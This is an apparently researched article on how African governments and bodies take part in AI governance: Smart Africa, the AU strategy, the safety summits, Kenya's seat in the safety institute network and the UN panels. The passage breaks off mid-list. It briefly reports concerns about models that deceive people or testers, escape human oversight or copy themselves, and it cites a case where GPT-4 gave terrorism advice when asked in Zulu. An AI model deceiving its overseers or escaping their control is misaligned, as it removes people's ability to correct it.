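# Smart Africa and African Perspectives in Global AI Governance

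## Smart Africa, the African Union and the AI positions they have agreed

Smart Africa is an alliance of African states that promotes a single digital market and common digital policy, with companies and international bodies as partners. The African Union (AU) is a separate continental organisation with 55 member states. Since 2021, African governments have used both bodies to develop common positions on artificial intelligence (AI), to guide their own laws and to gain influence over international rules that other countries mostly write.

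Much of the international argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI safety is the study of how such models could do harm and how to prevent it. People disagree about how broad the field should be. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) includes social, economic and environmental harms along with technical failures and threats to human survival. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set them up after the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and some now use "security" instead of "safety" in their names. Segun and colleagues found no such institute in Africa in 2025 and want one.

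Africa builds almost no frontier models. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a research organisation in Addis Ababa, puts the continent's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 1%. Africa has 18% of the world's people, or 1.46 billion, and half of them are online, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). Most Africans therefore encounter these models as users, or as people affected by decisions that others make with them. Segun and colleagues argue that rules drawn up without Africans will miss the dangers the continent faces, and that defining safety in purely technical terms will keep social and economic harm off the agenda. The AU says Africans are absent because the meetings take place in expensive cities in rich countries, officials often do not hear of them, and too few can follow the technical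 discussion.

### An alliance beside the Union

Smart Africa dates from 2013, and its membership has grown since. Techpoint Africa and CIO Africa, covering the announcement of its AI council in February 2025, gave 39 and 40 member countries. By November, a Smart Africa press release carried by allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), put the number of heads of state on its board at 42. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, chairs the board. It also includes the AU's commissioner for energy and infrastructure, the head of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecoms), and representatives of companies and donors. Lacina Koné has run the secretariat since 2019.

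Those company seats are the clearest difference between Smart Africa and the AU, whose decision-making bodies include only governments. Unlike Smart Africa, the AU can also adopt treaties for its members to ratify, and it has a Peace and Security Council with powers under a protocol. In practice the two organisations overlap. Smart Africa describes itself as endorsed by the AU, according to allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit 2026* (2026), and one of its project managers, Olivier Gakwaya, worked on the main AI documents of both organisations. Outside donors have backed much of Smart Africa's AI work. The German government supported its first policy document, and the Gates Foundation supported the planning of its AI council.

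### The 2021 Blueprint

The first document, *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021), set out how an African government might draft a national AI strategy, at a time when Mauritius was one of the few to have one. South Africa led the project as the alliance's "champion" for AI, with support from Germany's development ministry and its agency GIZ. Three consultants at the firm GFA wrote the text, and South African officials and academics edited it with staff from GIZ and Smart Africa. Rwanda, Uganda, the AU, the World Bank, Microsoft and Intel also contributed.

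Sedola and colleagues advise governments to work on skills, the path from research to products, public-private partnerships, digital infrastructure, and regulation. For the continent as a whole, they propose shared policy-making, a common pool of open government data, and a cloud platform to connect national computing resources. They also want a common data protection regulation, mainly to give investors certainty about the rules.

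They argue that a government should pass binding law only where it has identified a particular problem that neither the market nor "soft law" (codes of conduct, professional guidelines, technical standards) can deal with. They name three areas, chiefly matters of commercial law, where binding law is probably unavoidable: copyright and patents, the legal regime for investment and accountability, and unfair competition. For the rest, they favour tools such as regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision.

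The chapter on governance and ethics takes up five of the document's 68 pages. It covers biased training data, privacy, and automated decisions about housing or health care, and it repeats a UN panel's recommendation that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. The chapter, written before ChatGPT's release, does not discuss danger from very capable models. International rules get even less space. Sedola and colleagues observe that representatives of large developed countries, notably in Europe and the United States, fill many of the boards that guide AI ethics, and they recommend sending more African delegates to the committees that write technical standards. They also argue that Africa will get more out of global cooperation if it first agrees on a common position, which the AU has been trying to produce ever since.

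### The Continental AI Strategy

The AU's Executive Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, adopted the Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy has 15 action areas. Most aim to increase the use of AI by governments, by firms and in sectors such as farming and health, or to build the data, computing, skills, research and investment this requires. Others cover regulation, ethics, media literacy and cooperation within Africa. The eleventh, on technical standards for the safety and security of AI systems, is the only one devoted to safety. The fourteenth covers African participation in global AI governance.

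The African Union first treats AI safety much like ordinary cybersecurity, as a matter of keeping intruders out of AI systems and finding and containing breaches. It then widens the idea to include disinformation, illegal surveillance, online violence against women, attacks on critical infrastructure, and military systems that might escalate a conflict by wrongly predicting one. The strategy's three categories of threat (digital, political and physical) come from a British government paper on generative AI, which is credited in a footnote. Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, objects to African frameworks, including the AU's, that import outside models with little adaptation to local legal traditions and ways of knowing, and this borrowing is a small example. The AU also asks its Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on the "future planetary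 and existential risks of AI", but none of the actions listed under that recommendation deals specifically with such risks.

The safety section contains four concrete promises. The AU was to set up an expert group on AI, peace and security; designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security; hold an annual conference on the subject; and ensure that states upgraded their cybersecurity strategies. The timetable scheduled the governance frameworks and the centres for 2025 and 2026, a review for 2027, and the core projects from 2028.

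One of the new bodies, the expert group, now exists. The Peace and Security Council had asked for one in June 2024, a month before ministers adopted the strategy, and the AU formed it in March 2025. It has nine members, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*, and Itodo, who heads the civic organisation Yiaga Africa, chairs it. The group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to plan a Common African Position on AI. Ministers asked the Commission to speed up work on both the Common African Position and a study they had first requested almost two years earlier, in the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), dated 16 April.

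The other promises have become more general. In the same communiqué, ministers told the Commission to "explore" a centre of excellence on AI for research, training and policy coordination, with no specific mandate on safety. In February 2026, AU leaders decided to hold an "AI for Africa Conference" every year, after a first one in Cape Town in September 2025. Neither the communiqué nor Amani Africa's review of the AU's work on AI mentions a separate safety conference or progress on technical standards. National governments have not filled the gap. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

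The AU's demands have changed. The April communiqué is its fullest recent statement, and its main theme is sovereignty. Ministers want Africa to control its own AI technology and data. They support policies that would keep data on the continent, transfer technology to it and require disclosure of source code, which most sellers of frontier models would resist. They also want "meaningful human control" to guide the rules, and a network of national AI centres to help Africa take a common position abroad. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see this as a turn away from the enthusiasm of the Peace and Security Council's first AI session in 2024. They would still like the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons and drones, the water and electricity that data centres consume, and jobs.

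They also warn that AI policy inside the AU is in danger of fragmenting. Responsibility is already divided. The infrastructure department produced the strategy, while the department for political affairs, peace and security is responsible for the advisory group. In February 2026 the heads of state also made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the AU's Champion for AI. Smart Africa has its own council.

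### The Kigali summit and the Africa Declaration

The agreement with the most signatures, the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, came from a summit outside the regular processes of the AU and Smart Africa. Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa on 3 and 4 April 2025, with more than 1,000 officials, business people and academics present by The New Times's count. *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025), written for the UN Development Programme, reports that Kagame told them Africa had to be an active player in AI as well as a market for it. The summit closed with the declaration. AI Expo Africa's reprint of the text, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 52 states, the AU and Smart Africa as signatories. The only AU members missing are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic.

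According to the Centre for International Law in Singapore (CIL, 2025), the signatories undertook to train African AI specialists, set up frameworks for open data, build computing capacity under African control, and favour African suppliers through an "Africa-first" market approach. They also promised responsible national AI policies, an Africa AI Council, and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. There is reason to doubt the fund, the most prominent of these commitments, because a year later the African Union Peace and Security Council was still asking the Commission to speed up the creation of an "African Fund for AI". This may be the same fund, in which case the money had not arrived, or a second fund that also existed only on paper.

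Critics fault the declaration for saying little about safety, which is fair, at least if safety means the risks that come from the models themselves. The three stated aims, in the text that AI Expo Africa reprinted, are competitiveness, leadership in "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive" adoption, and responsible development and governance. CIL's list of key commitments includes nothing on testing advanced models, reporting incidents, or a safety institute. The signatories could answer that responsible governance covers safety, and that the summit's theme was jobs and the continent's young workforce.

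### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa announced the Africa AI Council two months before the Kigali summit. ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council* reported that all 15 members were to be presented there. Instead, governments approved the idea at the summit, and Koné still spoke of the Council as something to be established, The Star (2025) reported from Kigali. The members were named in November, after a call for nominations that drew more than 400 applications from people of 57 nationalities. Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union ran the selection.

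Seven members are the ministers responsible for digital affairs in Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. South Africa, which led the Blueprint, has no minister among them. Smart Africa calls the other eight members "independent". Four are executives of Google, Microsoft, the telecoms operator Orange and the AI company InstaDeep, and a fifth is the Gates Foundation's director for Africa. The remaining three are Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria who co-founded an AI company; Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub; and the head of a Tunisian media outlet. No member comes from a trade union or a human rights organisation.

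The Council's mandate is to give "strategic, actionable recommendations", and it cannot make rules. Its work falls under six themes: infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Safety is not a separate theme, so the Council would have to address it under governance.

Members of the Africa AI Council first met in person in March 2026, alongside a mobile industry trade fair in Barcelona, although African governments complain about the cost of meetings in rich countries. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reported progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but named no document or decision. Before the Council had any members, the Kenya-based firm Qhala was already working on an AI governance toolkit, an index of countries' readiness in AI talent, and a framework for a pan-African research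 centre.

On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa launched the AI Leaders Collective with the Digital Impact Alliance, its partner in an earlier network on data policy. Under the plan described in Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), one of the Council's six working groups picks a single practical question, and officials, researchers and company staff from Africa and elsewhere spend a short "sprint" comparing what they have tried. This is a sensible remedy for a body that talks in generalities. The organisers have yet to give dates for the first sprints or explain how they will choose participants. Neither this account nor the one from Barcelona mentions any finished work by the Council, whose visible record after a year consists of its membership, working groups and meetings.

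### Enforcement, and who gets a seat

Critics of these arrangements complain that nobody can enforce them, and that governments and technology firms have kept the seats for themselves.

The complaint about enforcement is hard to dispute. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, points out that the Continental AI Strategy is voluntary, so each government will carry out as much of it as its politics allow. In *Africa's AI Momentum Is Real. The Governance Beneath It Is Not*, Archer gives an example from South Africa, where the cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026 and the government published it on 10 April. The minister withdrew it on 27 April because its reference list contained academic articles that did not exist, most likely invented by an AI system. Archer, who runs a consultancy on this kind of failure, concludes that African governments produce frameworks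 that pass every formal check without anyone examining them. One bad draft is weak evidence for a conclusion about a whole continent. Public comment periods are also meant, roughly, to catch such errors, and these came to light within three weeks of publication.

Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, gives the best reply to the objection that the continental strategy binds nobody. Sidney argues that African governments already regulate AI through data protection law, limits on automated decisions and conditions on public purchasing, and that in some respects they moved earlier than richer countries. On this view, enforcement belongs to the states, so a non-binding continental strategy is no great failing. Sidney worries about "governance without power", meaning rules with too little leverage behind them. Some Africans want more of that power at continental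 level, through a charter or an agency, neither of which exists. The Peace and Security Council called in March 2025 for an African Charter on AI, which could bind the states that ratified it. Lassina Zerbo, a former prime minister, has argued for a continental AI agency, as TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* reported.

Ugwumba, in *Why 'Development' Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, argues that African strategies treat AI so thoroughly as a development tool that they present the companies selling it as partners and never as businesses to regulate. The best evidence comes from Nigeria, whose drafters took guidance from a Google report that recommends universal adoption of "cloud-first" policies, which make cloud services, a product Google sells, the default for computing. The drafters held their workshop with Google, Meta and Microsoft,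 and Google then supported the strategy with $2.1 million. The strategy's map of the AI sector lists Google and Microsoft as "enablers" and has no category for regulated companies. Ugwumba finds the same approach in the AU strategy, which invites foreign partners to speed up the use of AI and warns against foreign influence, but offers no test for distinguishing partnership from influence.

Ugwumba's argument fits the Africa AI Council well, though Ugwumba does not discuss it. Google, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation each have a seat, and the foundation also paid for Qhala's work on the Council's strategic plan. At the Kigali summit, Qhala, Google and the secretariat of Africa's free trade area ran a workshop on regulation for more than 45 policymakers and industry figures. None of this is secret or improper. Smart Africa can fairly point to the open call for members and to the part the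 AU and a UN agency played in choosing them. The Council also only gives advice, so it has no rulemaking power to hand over to anyone. But its influence lies in deciding which questions governments take up, and companies with products to sell have more seats on it than the people affected by the results.

In October 2026 a group of outsiders set up the Africa Public Interest AI Council, whose members include the Kenyan journalist John-Allan Namu. It plans to examine how AI policies affect public participation, culture and democracy, according to *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026). It also intends to advise governments on local languages and data ownership, according to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*. Smart Africa's council has few specialists in these subjects apart from Marivate and Chair. Both councils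 are advisory, so governments can ignore either one. The new council begins work as Kenya's 2027 election approaches.

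## African governments at the AI safety summits and in the safety institute network

African governments have presented their views on AI at a series of summits in Britain (November 2023), South Korea (May 2024), France (February 2025) and India (February 2026). Three African states signed the first summit's declaration and 12 signed the latest. The summits' focus also shifted from the dangers of frontier models towards access to the technology, which is closer to the priorities in African strategies. Kenya also joined the international network of AI safety institutes, although it had no such institute of its own.

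### What a signature commits a government to

The host of each summit chooses the theme and the guests, and its officials usually lead the drafting. Other governments comment on drafts, so the text is nearly final by the time ministers arrive. EU member states finished voting in writing on the Paris statement four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Before the New Delhi summit, they received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with a blank where the number of countries would go. This process favours governments with staff to read drafts.

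Signing one of the four summit declarations is a political promise. The EU filed the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", and none of the four requires a state to pass a law, pay money or open an institute. None provides for ratification, inspection or penalties. Countries can sign late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley text almost a year after the summit. A government that signs gains agreed wording that its officials can cite in later negotiations.

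### Bletchley Park

Britain called the 2023 summit to deal with frontier AI, and *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) expresses the most concern of the four summit declarations. In it, 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or because people fail to keep them under control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and held that companies building such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also acknowledged everyday risks such as bias and loss of privacy. Developing countries appear in one sentence, in which the signatories "welcome" policies that could help these countries build AI capacity, but no signatory promised money or computing power for this.

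Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories of the Bletchley Declaration. Nigeria's digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, told the summit that AI was a historic chance to spread access to knowledge and that its development had to be safe, ethical and inclusive, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*. Rwanda's minister, Paula Ingabire, also attended, but the article quoted her only on Rwanda's national AI policy. It linked Kenya's signature to a dispute at home, where the government had stopped the Worldcoin cryptocurrency project from scanning new customers' eyes while it investigated privacy concerns.

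South Africa was not among the signatories, as James (2023) reported for Reuters. The official list is headed "countries represented", which suggests that South Africa was absent rather than that it rejected the text.

### From three signatories to twelve

The lists of signatories come from the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the copy of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

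| Summit | Countries signing | African signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa; also the AU Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania |

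Africa's share of the signatories rose only from 11% in 2023 to 13% in 2026, because the number of signatories from other regions grew too. Only Kenya and Rwanda signed all four texts. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, are missing from the New Delhi list, as is the AU Commission. A government may be missing only because it was slow to approve the text. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries within days of the summit, one fewer than the Indian ministry's list.

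In Seoul, ministers still wrote at length about severe risks, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could deceive people, escape human oversight or copy themselves without permission. But they also gave innovation and inclusivity their own sections. They promised to promote outside testing of models developed on their own territory, which committed Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda to almost nothing. Those countries had more use for a line recognising that testing methods must take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. No African state took part in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), a narrower agreement that ten countries and the EU had signed the day before and that led to the institute network.

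The first priority in the Paris statement is to make AI more accessible in order to reduce digital divides. Other priorities concern jobs, energy and market concentration. Safety gets one short paragraph, which mostly commends the earlier summits. The signatories acknowledged the AU's Continental AI Strategy and listed the coming Kigali summit among the next milestones. These are the clearest signs of African work in any of the four texts. The United States and Britain did not sign, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported, so the agreement did not include the country where most frontier developers are based.

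African delegations came to Paris with similar concerns. Those from Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Senegal sought investment in digital infrastructure, according to Africa News Agency. The African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025), a press release on its commissioner's appearance at the summit, opened with the money AI could add to African economies.

New Delhi hosted the first of these summits in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration covers skills, access, science, energy efficiency and economic growth, but does not use the words "safety" or "frontier". Its section on "secure and trusted" AI recommends voluntary, industry-led measures and a shared collection of testing tools. On access, the signatories "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter for spreading AI resources more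 widely. The text is therefore much closer to African governments' priorities, but it does not entitle them to chips or funding.

There is little evidence that African pressure caused this change. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington research organisation with funding from Microsoft, described the summits as already moving from safety to adoption and innovation before Paris. It welcomed the shift as an easier message to sell politically, and did not attribute it to African or other Southern governments. Some richer countries have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names. African demands may well have helped, but the hosts already wanted to move in that direction.

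Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. No African country has yet hosted one in this series.

### Kenya's seat in the institute network

Much of the practical cooperation on testing models takes place outside the summits, in the network that US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched in Seoul. Italy and Germany had signed its founding statement and were potential members. But in September 2024, Raimondo and secretary of state Antony Blinken announced that Kenya would get the last of the initial places, according to CSIS. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented the country at the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The Kenyan state broadcaster KBC called Kenya the first and only African country in the group in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

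Kenya had no safety institute, and shortly before the meeting its government had not said whether it would set one up. Kenya could still join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes because the network's mission statement (2024) also includes "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety and evaluation. Segun and colleagues found that Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds of safety activity they looked for: government policy, government action and work by outside organisations.

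In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

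Membership lets Kenya attend technical workshops, see how others test models, and have a say in shared guidance. The network completed its first guide to good practice around its meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. Singapore's institute published a paper on testing whole AI systems in realistic settings, Canada's on what evaluators should disclose, and France's on what to test when time, expertise and computing power are short. The subjects of the Singaporean and French papers matter a good deal in Africa, but all three papers came from countries with their own institutes.

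Without a laboratory, Kenya can comment on other members' methods but has few results of its own to compare with theirs. The established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each in 2024, most of them technical, and budgets of around $10 million a year, though Britain's was about $65 million. CSIS recommended that members' influence match what they contribute, which would leave the United States and Britain in the lead and Kenya in a more specialised role. The network worked by consensus at the time, but members with more expertise tend to have more influence whatever the voting rules.

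Another obstacle is computing power. Segun and colleagues say African groups don't have enough to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models, which involve giving a model a large number of tasks and scoring its answers. Joining the network does not give them access to the models either. The established institutes can often examine models before release, but only through voluntary arrangements with the companies, as Orembo (2026) explains in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. The law may also limit which sensitive details institutes can share with one another. Kenya could therefore learn how Britain tests a model but be unable to repeat the test.

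Orembo, who sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, regards Kenya's seat in the network as an encouraging first step, along with a regulatory sandbox at the country's Communications Authority. Orembo thinks Kenya still needs the technical capacity to test imported systems and contribute its own benchmarks. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) are more critical. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, published six months after Kenya joined, they describe Africa's "exclusion" from the network's discussions. They are wrong about membership, though closer to the truth about influence. They also make the best case for attending, because it requires little and governments may hear about risks they would not otherwise be told about.

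### Who would run an African testing body

African researchers have made three main proposals for building the missing capacity, and differ most over who should be in charge. Wiaterek and colleagues want Smart Africa's Africa AI Council to first convene a temporary working group of African safety experts, which would draft a common position and speak for the Council abroad. The Council would then set up a permanent regional task force. Orembo prefers a regional safety institute that works through the AU and builds on the AU's data policy framework and Continental AI Strategy. Segun and colleagues want a dedicated institute for the continent, but do not say which organisation it should belong to.

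The proposed roles overlap. The task force would check that models in use meet safety standards, study how risks appear in particular countries, and help governments set up national units. As those units matured, it would become a forum for sharing what they had learned. The institute proposed by Segun and colleagues would test African-made models, form local teams on problems such as disinformation, represent African priorities internationally, and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Orembo focuses on imported systems and wants civil society groups involved throughout, because they often encounter harm before it appears in any official report.

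None of the three gives a budget. A typical institute cost $10 million a year in 2024, which is a rough guide, though a body covering dozens of countries and languages might need more. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that a shared task force would be quicker and cheaper to set up than separate national bodies, which can take one to two years or longer. Orembo also considers it unrealistic to set up a sophisticated testing institute in each of Africa's 54 countries. Segun and colleagues suggest that companies and non-profit organisations provide some of the funding, which would raise questions about the institute's independence if it tested those companies' models.

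That problem is more immediate for the task force. Wiaterek and colleagues, writing before the Council had any members, expected it to favour innovation over heavy regulation. Google and Microsoft executives now sit on the Council, so a task force under it would be checking the products of companies with a say in its work. The AU has no company seats, but it moves slowly, as it has with its promised safety centre.

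An African body, whoever ran it, would also have to persuade foreign companies to let it examine their models before release. Segun and colleagues suggest gaining leverage through an annual AU forum where all 55 member states would bargain with technology suppliers together. A small team with an ordinary customer account can look for some failures without anyone's permission, though. Wiaterek and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu.

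None of the three proposals has got under way, and Orembo was still making the case for an AU institute in July 2026.

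## African members of the United Nations bodies on AI

Each member state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, and African states hold 54 of the 193 votes, or 28%. They need no invitation to take part, whereas a summit host chooses its guests, and only three African governments signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. This explains much of why many African governments prefer to discuss AI rules at the UN. Kihaki's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* reports that they increasingly take the continent's digital agenda there.

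Those votes, though numerous, have limited effect because Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind states and the two AI bodies that the Assembly created in 2025 cannot make rules. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, objects to both bodies. African governments therefore have the most influence in a forum with little power over the companies whose models they import.

### The Advisory Body

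UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. The official list, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), has 39 names, including Guterres's technology envoy. Six are listed with an African country. It is unclear from the list whether this is their country of citizenship or birth, and for some of the six it is a poor guide to where they worked.

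Four of the African members had careers mainly in Africa. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a lecturer at Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University in Senegal, oversaw the purchase of the country's supercomputer and helped the AU draft its Continental AI Strategy. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, led the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Philip Thigo advised Kenya's presidency and later represented the country in the network of AI safety institutes. Mohamed Farahat is an Egyptian lawyer who has worked on digital rights and internet governance.

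The other two worked for American organisations, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Abeba Birhane, listed under Ethiopia, advised the Mozilla Foundation and taught at Trinity College Dublin. James Manyika, listed under Zimbabwe, took a first degree there but was a senior vice president at Google, which sells AI, and vice-chair of a committee that advises the US president on AI. As one of the Body's two co-chairs, Manyika was also its most senior African member.

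The Body finished its work in 2024 with the report *Governing AI for Humanity*. Three of its proposals matched what African governments had been asking for: an international scientific panel, a dialogue on AI governance open to every state, and a global fund to help countries build AI capacity. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus. The fund has made much less progress. In July 2026, the new scientific panel still described a Global Fund on AI as a proposal by the Secretary-General.

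### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes an annual assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it may not set rules or prescribe policy. It does not cover military AI, so the AU's advisory group on AI, peace and security can expect little help from it on autonomous weapons.

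An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the Panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The vote was 117 to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links to a large state-owned bank. The United Nations' account of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention. No African government voted against the Panel, but 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote and the account does not name the 117 that voted in favour, so the strength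 of African support is unclear.

Eight of the panel's 40 members come from African countries, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Four have posts in Europe or North America: Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg. Bissyandé also co-founded CITADEL, an AI research centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, who also sits on Smart Africa's Africa AI Council, teaches at the University of Pretoria, and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Uganda heads the AI centre at Makerere University. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde heads the company CoastGIS and advises governments.

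The eight serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Senegal's government, for example, has no right to tell Dieng which dangers to include in the annual report, and Dieng cannot commit Senegal to anything. Members can still have their own priorities. In a statement published by AI4D (2026), a network of African AI laboratories, Bissyandé promised to push for assessments that reflect life in developing countries, on subjects from AI safety to language. Burkina Faso's government may not share those priorities. Ukraine's complaint suggests that governments do not entirely believe members act independently of their states.

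### What the Panel found about poorer countries

The Panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, four months after it first met, and a full report will follow in 2027. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, as disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has fewer means to prevent harm or recover from it.

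Language is one of the clearest examples, because models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local forms of misuse, such as an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. Orembo cites another of the Panel's examples, in which a machine translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The Panel also cites an estimate that over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages now have enough online speakers and data for AI developers to include them properly. The gap is therefore partly due to a lack of investment.

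The Panel also distinguishes access to AI from influence over it. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services can gain the use of AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) can partly reduce this dependence, since sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot cut off access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see how they use the model. The Panel suggests national and regional safety institutes as one way for countries to build their own expertise, which supports the African proposals for a shared testing body. It also cites a count by the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

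Orembo takes the report as support for the view that international AI safety work overlooks harm in Africa. This reading is fair but incomplete, because the Panel gives equally serious attention to models that deceive their testers and to the loss of human control over AI agents. The Panel also has limited evidence on poorer countries. It acknowledges that most research on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking places, so its statements about Africa often rest on much less data than its statements about the United States.

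### The first Global Dialogue

Governments received the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member could attend, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. The Dialogue is meant to compare practices and make national rules more compatible, and it has no regulatory or enforcement powers.

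Orembo reports that the safety session dealt with making national frameworks compatible, so delegates spent little time on what "safety" should mean. Scientists warned about deceptive frontier models, while most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity. A South African delegate demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries, and a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. Orembo mentions no joint statement from the African Group, the bloc of African states at the UN, or agreed text that took up the South African demand. The nearest thing to a collective position came earlier, at the February vote, when Uruguay called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in AI governance. Uruguay was speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing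 countries that includes most of Africa.

*AI Futures*, a collection from Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in Cape Town, set out to frame the agenda in advance instead of responding to one set elsewhere. The institute sees fragmented rules as a large part of the problem. Its *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) argues that incompatible rules hurt Africans more than others, because Africans have little say in those rules and foreign countries already benefit more from African data than Africans do.

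The longest list of requests came from the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which sent the UN a written submission after consulting academics, campaigners, officials and a Meta employee. Ruttkamp-Bloem, formerly of the Advisory Body, was among them. The Observatory wanted:

- a fund for computing power in the Global South, with fragile states especially in mind;
- "red lines" based on human rights, ideally in a global convention;
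- regular assessments of the evidence for each region, led by the Scientific Panel;
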